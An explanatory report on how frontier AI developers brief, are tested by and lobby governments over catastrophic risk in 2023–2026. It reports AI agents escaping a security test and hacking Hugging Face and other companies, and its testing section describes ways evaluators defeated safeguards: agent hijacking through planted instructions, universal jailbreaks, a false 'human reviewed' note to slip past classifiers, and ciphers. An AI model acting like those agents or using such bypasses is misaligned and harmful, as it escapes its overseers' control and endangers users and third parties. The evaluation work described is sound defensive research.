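# How Frontier AI Developers Engage Governments on Catastrophic Risk, and Whether This Affects Competition

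## Who talks to whom, and what counts as catastrophic risk?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2023 these companies have dealt regularly with governments over catastrophic risk, the danger that their models will contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. This engagement consists of briefing officials, submitting models for testing, filing legally required reports, signing pledges, giving advice and lobbying. Because the companies compete hard with one another, and the United States and China treat AI as a contest between states, engagement may affect how fast and how carefully AI is developed. Officials, researchers and the companies disagree about the direction of the effect.

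### The companies and the officials

Few companies develop frontier AI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers' safety practices twice a year, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. Moonshot AI of Beijing also belongs on the list. Its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a government cannot recall these models after release.

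Officials want different things from these companies. Technical testers want access to the model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models under agreements with developers. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Security agencies look for attackers and spies. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of "distilling" American models (extracting their capabilities through mass queries) on an industrial scale. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, and China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

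Legislators hold hearings, draft bills and send people to ask questions, though companies can refuse to meet them. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Regulators receive reports and set conditions. That same month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described talks about such curbs between Chinese authorities and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

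Developers now also deal with heads of government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a one-page accord on safety controls. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and others attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A week earlier, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) listed both Chinese companies among the expected speakers at the Council, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

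Engagement means different things in the two countries. American developers have mostly negotiated over voluntary measures, whereas the Chinese government imposes many safeguards, as Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* points out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized the Chinese firms' strategy for highly advanced AI, calling their deference to official guidance "complete passivity."

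### A threshold in deaths and dollars

"Catastrophic" is a loose word until a law attaches a number to it. California did so in Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the statute, in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

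- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if it comes from information already public in similar form or from lawful federal government activity. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that five to eight companies currently qualify. New York first set its harm threshold at 100 people and later lowered it to California's figure, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

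An airliner crash would exceed 50 casualties, so that number alone does not make the definition demanding. Researchers often use a much higher threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about harms of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is 20,000 times California's casualty figure and 100 times its dollar figure. A company and an official who both say "catastrophic" may therefore mean very different events.

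### Four recurring dangers

Most leading American developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. These three and a fourth, loss of control over AI systems, come up repeatedly in developers' contact with governments.

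Cyberattack has the most evidence behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. California's definition covers cyberattacks only when a model conducts them with no meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude attacks by a criminal who directs the model step by step. Such criminals are a central concern in the companies' frameworks.

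The usual measure of biological and chemical weapons risk is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI's two-level framework rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the laboratory work without human intervention. Mint reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to produce biological weapons.

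Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This was largely hypothetical when developers and governments began official contact. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The published accounts report no harm close to California's threshold, but the statute describes this kind of conduct.

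Automated AI research is AI doing the work of AI researchers at an expert level. If such systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in mid-2026 that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. California's list doesn't include this danger, perhaps because it injures nobody by itself, though it brings the other dangers closer. The danger also arises inside the company, so pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, may come too late if the developer's own researchers have been using the model for months.

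### Six channels

Contact over these dangers runs through six main channels.

| Channel | What happens | Who starts it | Public? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | A company tells officials what a model can do | Either side | Rarely | No |
| Testing | Government evaluators examine a model | Either side, usually by agreement | In part | Not under US federal law |
| Mandatory report | A company publishes or files what a law demands | Legislature | In part | Yes |
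| Pledge | A company makes a promise to a government | Often the government | Yes | No |
| Advisory seat | A company joins a committee or answers a consultation | Government | Usually | No |
| Lobbying | A company presses for or against a rule | Company | In part | No |

The last column needs some care because a pledge, or voluntary commitment, carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. The White House accord of September 2026 is typical. It calls for internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it neither sets penalties nor specifies who chooses the auditor. Even so, a request without legal force can strongly influence a company. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government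 asked for time to assess the model.

The amount made public also varies within a channel. California law requires developers to publish their frameworks but keeps incident reports out of public records. Consultations can be more open than committees. The California Department of Technology is gathering views on how the state should define a frontier model, and it makes every response public with the sender's name. A company that asks for a narrower definition there must do so publicly, but could ask privately in a meeting.

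### From pledges to a first statute, 2023 to 2025

The present arrangements began with voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. That same month, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September. In November, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up the institute that became UK AISI, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so.

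Attempts to put duties into law met more resistance. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded earlier federal AI directives in an order that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes as an effort to enhance American dominance and remove regulatory barriers. That June the US institute was renamed CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 on September 29, 2025, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. Trump's accord with the six executives came exactly a year later.

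### Two kinds of race

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing companies or states to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. A developer that holds a model back for extra tests is the only one to lose time, while everyone benefits from a safer model, including the rival that did not wait. In remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

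Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 AI risks, tied with dangerous capabilities at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, they gave a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. These figures are averaged opinions and do not measure how often competition leads to catastrophe.

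The survey's definition groups developers with "state-like actors", but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. A national law can slow every company under its jurisdiction at once, so none loses ground to a domestic rival. No legislature governs both the United States and China, so slowing both would require an agreement and a way to check compliance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) associates light regulation with corporate racing, and a US government project to dominate AI with an arms race between states. Barnett and Scher estimate that the government project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, since fewer people would hold the technology, but raise the risk of war from middling to high. These ratings are their own judgments, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt.

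The race between states and the race between companies also reinforce each other. Trump resists limits on the industry partly because he regards it as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). American developers have said they could support a pause in frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. As long as that condition stands, competition between states gives each company a reason to keep racing.

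### Four views of what engagement does

Four views of engagement recur in the debate, and more than one may be true of the same event.

Some people argue that engagement restrains developers because tests and reports expose carelessness, and because a rule that applies to everyone lets a cautious company slow down without being overtaken. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's request in November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Evidence for this view would be a developer acting more safely than it would have on its own. Anthropic's decision that month to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is weak evidence, since no government ordered it.

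Critics such as David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, see the same proposals as regulatory capture, in which public rules come to favour the firms they are meant to govern. Sacks argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small ones cannot, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). California's revenue threshold partly addresses this objection by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies, but it does not address the worry that large companies write the standards others must later meet. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and its text acknowledges that its measures could become law.

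A third possibility is that companies' warnings worsen rivalry between states. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower development, and for tighter curbs on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead. The state-owned China Daily dismissed the appeal as a "coordinated play" to protect US dominance, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported. But on the day of that editorial, an official Chinese standards body published a framework that warned of recursive self-improvement. So Beijing shared at least some of the concern but objected to the terms on which the Americans had raised it.

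The remaining view is that engagement gives governments arbitrary power over firms. The main evidence for it is the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security. The suspension lasted from June 12 to June 30, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This order and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 led some observers to speak of de facto licensing, in which companies need official approval to release a model although no law requires it. Those who believe that engagement restrains developers can also cite the suspension, since a government did stop a model that worried it. Whether the suspension was arbitrary depends largely on whether officials applied criteria that Anthropic could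 have known in advance and that they would have applied equally to its competitors.

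## What do companies tell officials in private briefings?

Officials usually first learn what a model can do from its developer, in a private briefing. Outsiders know about the 2026 briefings mostly from company statements, congressional aides and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts tend to cover who met, when and on what subject, but seldom what anyone said.

### How a briefing works

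Either companies or officials can ask for a private briefing. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. Dianne Penn, a product manager, told The Verge (2026) that the company had briefed senior officials. Staff on at least three congressional committees then held or requested briefings on the model, according to a Politico story cited in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026).

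Chief executives generally meet with senators and White House staff, while policy and technical employees deal with agencies and committees. Some meetings include a demonstration. In the cases below, the meetings were most often followed by a negotiation over which agencies could use the model.

Private briefings can be closed to the public without being classified. On March 18, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) lists the subjects as the copying of advanced models, the sharing of sensitive technology across borders, and cybersecurity. The committee's staff received classified briefings the following month. Participants in a classified briefing can discuss specific weaknesses more frankly, but they can't repeat what they heard to outside experts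 who could check it.

### Anthropic's briefings on Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to about 40 companies and organizations. It also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services and which their operators look to for warnings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA did not have the model, so the agency had to rely on Anthropic's description. Commerce's testing body, CAISI, was reportedly examining Mythos, and the National Security Agency was using it.

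CISA got access later, and by early July it was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders complained that the national cyber director's office had not adequately briefed them on using the model.

The most senior meeting was on April 17, between Amodei, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic's spokesperson said they had discussed cybersecurity, "America's lead in the AI race, and AI safety". The White House called it an introductory meeting about collaboration and balancing innovation with safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports both statements and adds that Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. In the Associated Press' *White House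 Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO Over its New AI Technology* (2026), an official said that any technology the government might use would first need a technical evaluation. So the two sides were discussing safety risks and a possible government purchase at the same time.

On May 18, Palyekar and Parashuraman of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board's finance ministries and central banks at the request of Andrew Bailey, the board's chair. The board coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, said in April that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

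The Financial Stability Board met in London two weeks later. In its statement (2026), the Board warned that powerful new models could sharply increase cyber risk, and that rushed or badly executed patching could add to that risk. The statement does not mention Anthropic, so it does not show whether the briefing took place. Bailey repeated the warning in an August 28 letter to G20 ministers, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

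State officials got their information less directly. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a security bulletin of April 28, passes on what "Anthropic indicates" about the model. It dates the preview's release to April 14, but Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), published on April 16, puts the launch in the previous week.

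### OpenAI's demonstration and the classified sessions

OpenAI was briefing many of the same people about a competing product. On April 21, a week after it began releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model capable of hacking, it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal employees, most of whom handle day-to-day cyber defence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told them that the company's release plan would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to a small group.

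OpenAI was also talking to state governments and starting briefings for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the allied briefings were meant to get these governments vetted and signed up for the model. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

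In April, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave House Homeland Security staff separate classified briefings. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the new models, what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings that week for Senate and House committees and the White House. Anthropic said its briefing was part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

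Another briefing the same week covered jailbroken models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that committee members saw how these models could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Most shootings and bombings would fall below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the demonstration that members publicly expressed alarm about was mainly about smaller harms.

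### Altman's visit in July

On July 21, Lehane announced that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on the company's next family of models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), the briefings were to cover the models' capabilities, especially their effects on work. Officials were writing a framework for safety reviews at the time. Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, described a more commercial aim, to push for quick approval. The main exhibits were to be the disproof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and teams of AI agents working together.

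By then OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

Spokespeople for Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno confirmed meetings with Altman on July 29, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models with US senators*. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus. The White House meeting with Wiles is less certain. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) called it likely, and The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* said Altman was still "set to" see her that week.

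The Free Press Journal took its headline from Altman's reply to a reporter who asked whether OpenAI's systems might have hacked anyone else. If Altman made the same admission to the senators, neither he nor they announced it. Officials also shared information with the company, since Altman had already seen the draft of the review framework, which the White House discussed with companies on August 4.

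### Anthropic's call of September 15

In the September meeting, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and its leading figure in Washington, spoke virtually with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. They discussed AI safety risks, according to people familiar with the call cited in The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Three days earlier, on September 12, Amodei had published the essay calling for slower development, and President Trump had publicly dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

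Michael had already publicly rejected departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's claim that AI could kill all humans, and Lutnick already wanted to counter negative talk about AI before the November elections. Brown, who explained the risks, had also led the summer negotiations to lift export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic declined to comment. The Defense Department, which Anthropic was suing for blacklisting it, said its stance on the company had not changed.

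### Which risks came up

| Date in 2026 | Company and audience | Reported subjects | Did it take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Anthropic, House Homeland Security members | Copying of models, technology transfer, cybersecurity | Yes |
| By mid-April | Anthropic, CISA and Commerce | Mythos's capabilities, chiefly hacking | Yes, Anthropic says |
| April 17 | Anthropic, Wiles and Bessent | Cybersecurity, the American lead, AI safety | Yes |
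| April 21 | OpenAI, about 50 federal cyber staff | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Yes |
| Late April | OpenAI, Five Eyes governments | Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber | Starting that week |
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic separately, House Homeland Security staff | Cyber models, critical infrastructure, Chinese copying | Yes |
| After May 18 | Anthropic, Financial Stability Board | Weaknesses Mythos found in the financial system | Unconfirmed |
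| July 29 | OpenAI, senators | New models and, briefly, the hack | Yes |
| September 15 | Anthropic, Lutnick and Michael | AI safety risks | Yes, unnamed sources say |

Cybersecurity came up in each of the first seven contacts. In July it came up because of the hack, which was also a case of loss of control. Rivalry with China came up in three contacts, in discussions of copying, technology transfer or the American lead. Biological weapons and automated AI research do not appear in the list.

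The briefings may still have covered dangers other than cyber risk. "AI safety" could refer to any of them, and classified sessions may have covered more than an aide would tell a reporter. The companies were also introducing models distinguished by their hacking ability, often to people whose job is to stop hackers. Briefings for a biosecurity office might have had a different focus.

Still, the absence of biological weapons is a change. In July 2023, Amodei warned senators that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years, according to the Future of Life Institute. That period ended in July 2026, when an official could reasonably have asked how the forecast had turned out. Legislators were still concerned about the danger in September, when Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable, according to Hindustan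 Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Congress heard about loss of control and automated research mainly from people outside the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for September 16 with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*). On September 30, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that AI had about a 50% chance of taking over the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He warned that people at the companies would then depend on AI-written explanations of what was happening (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

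Who briefs officials therefore seems to affect which dangers they hear about. People outside the companies also favoured cyber risk, however. Even after Coxon's resignation, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing from administration officials on model testing, technology transfers to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred that Congress meet with top AI executives, The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

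There is good evidence that cyber risk dominated the reported briefings, but weaker evidence that it displaced other topics. Displacement is most plausible for automated research, because little that officials can see from outside a company would prompt them to ask about it.

### Advisory seats and changes of employer

Some company executives have advised the US government from official positions. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to a new AI Safety and Security Board. The department ended all memberships on its advisory committees in January 2025. That June, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Executives can also have early influence without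 an official position, as Altman did when he saw the draft framework.

People also move between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

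Officials hired from developers know what to ask in a briefing and can recognize an answer that lacks substance. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. These cases don't show which effect is stronger.

### The information problem

In a briefing, the company decides which abilities to demonstrate and which incidents to mention. An official without access to the model cannot easily tell what is missing. CISA was in this situation in April, though other agencies already had Mythos. At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, more than 60 senators listened to technology executives but were not allowed to ask questions, according to Raw Story's *Who runs Washington?* Senator Cynthia Lummis still found the session informative.

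Companies may not have some of the information officials want. On October 5, 2026, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), none could say how big the risk was. If they had no estimate to give under oath, they probably had none for private briefings either.

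A warning about a model can also advertise it, because an agency told that the model finds flaws in every major operating system learns of both a danger and a very useful tool. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News asked more generally what the companies stood to gain by warning about their own systems.

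An editorial in Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for what it did alongside its warning, which included withholding the model, publishing a detailed account of it, briefing the government and helping others patch their software. Withholding a product costs a company revenue, so it is more persuasive than a press release. But Anthropic's motives are hard to separate, because the limited release also led to talks with agencies that wanted to be included. If officials can use the model themselves, they can determine whether the warning was accurate more easily than why Anthropic gave it.

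The best argument for private briefings is that officials can't get the information as early from anyone else. When Anthropic was preparing to brief financial regulators, only about 40 organizations had access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws found by Claude Mythos*. A central bank outside that group could hear from Anthropic, or wait until a similar model became widely available and perhaps until criminals had used it. A partial account in April may be more useful to a bank supervisor than a full one in October. That justifies holding briefings, but not relying on them alone. House staff heard from OpenAI and Anthropic in separate sessions, which at least let them compare two competitors' accounts.

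Critics want more of these discussions to be public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of its nine closed forums on AI, and argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of legislation. Schumer, who organized the forums, blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

Public hearings have problems too. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear in New York only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena. Companies also can't describe an unpatched software flaw in public without helping attackers. That reason for secrecy is much weaker for automated research and loss of control.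 For example, a company could tell legislators how much of its research is now done by AI without giving anyone a working exploit.

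## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

Testing lets officials check what a developer told them in a briefing. The developer signs an agreement with a government body and gives its evaluators access to a model, often with safeguards reduced. The evaluators test the model and report their findings, and the developer decides what to change before release. Evaluators may test the model again after release. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release under these agreements.

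### The agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

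The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It attributed the renegotiation to directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among these five companies.

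Wide participation makes a developer less likely to fall behind competitors while waiting for tests. But the agreements are voluntary, and NIST announced no common testing period, so a developer could still gain time by handing over its model late.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some covered advanced models that developers had not yet released.

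UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. These give it access to models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that, unlike a regulator, it neither approves nor bans models.

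### What the evaluators receive

When a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, evaluators can't tell whether it could have answered. To find out, they need a version that won't refuse. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed for this purpose, according to NIST. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need the complete system and preferably an explanation of how it works.

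Anthropic gave American and British evaluators both kinds of access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company supplied several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. Evaluators could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each layer of defence. They also received design documents, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules on prohibited requests. They could see how Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen messages for harmful content, scored each attempt, so they knew immediately whether a change to an attack was helping.

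An attack that evaluators develop with this help exposes a real weakness. But because criminals don't have the same help, the attack is poor evidence of how soon an outsider would find that weakness.

Only people with access to classified information can judge some of a model's answers. For example, an evaluator can't check whether a model has correctly described part of a nuclear weapon without knowing the correct description. According to a NIST presentation, a national security memorandum under President Biden required the institute to coordinate classified testing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments.

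Specialists from other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop new tests, assess risks jointly and give CAISI regular feedback on its evaluations. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

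Membership doesn't guarantee access to a particular model. CISA, a founding member, reportedly had to wait for Mythos.

### What testing found in 2025

The most detailed public accounts of testing come from the companies. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half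 the time. In certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report, but the evaluators had found them in a product that customers could already use. The episode is therefore better evidence for continuing to test after release than for testing beforehand.

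The British project concerned safeguards against the misuse of models for biological weapons. UK AISI began work in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with certain restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, since a ban would have ended the experiment.

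The evaluators looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safety rules across many different requests. They attacked by hand and with automated tools, then attacked again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. One group of faults had allowed harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

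UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. Late in the project, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. To do so, OpenAI would have to connect the warnings to one person, which would be harder if the attacker used many accounts.

Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the screening system on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The agencies found that they could get text past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness. It redesigned the safeguards after a more sophisticated universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic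 did not say how long the repairs took, but described daily contact with the evaluators during critical phases.

The companies chose what to include in these accounts, but the AI Security Institute and NIST both directed readers to them, so the two institutes presumably accepted the facts. Neither company reported delaying a release because of a finding, and OpenAI launched two products while the British project was under way. Testing of this kind can improve safeguards without taking much of a developer's time, so competing developers can agree to it more easily, but it does little to slow the race between them.

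### Cyberattack tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures what models can do. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. To test hacking, it uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long series of steps.

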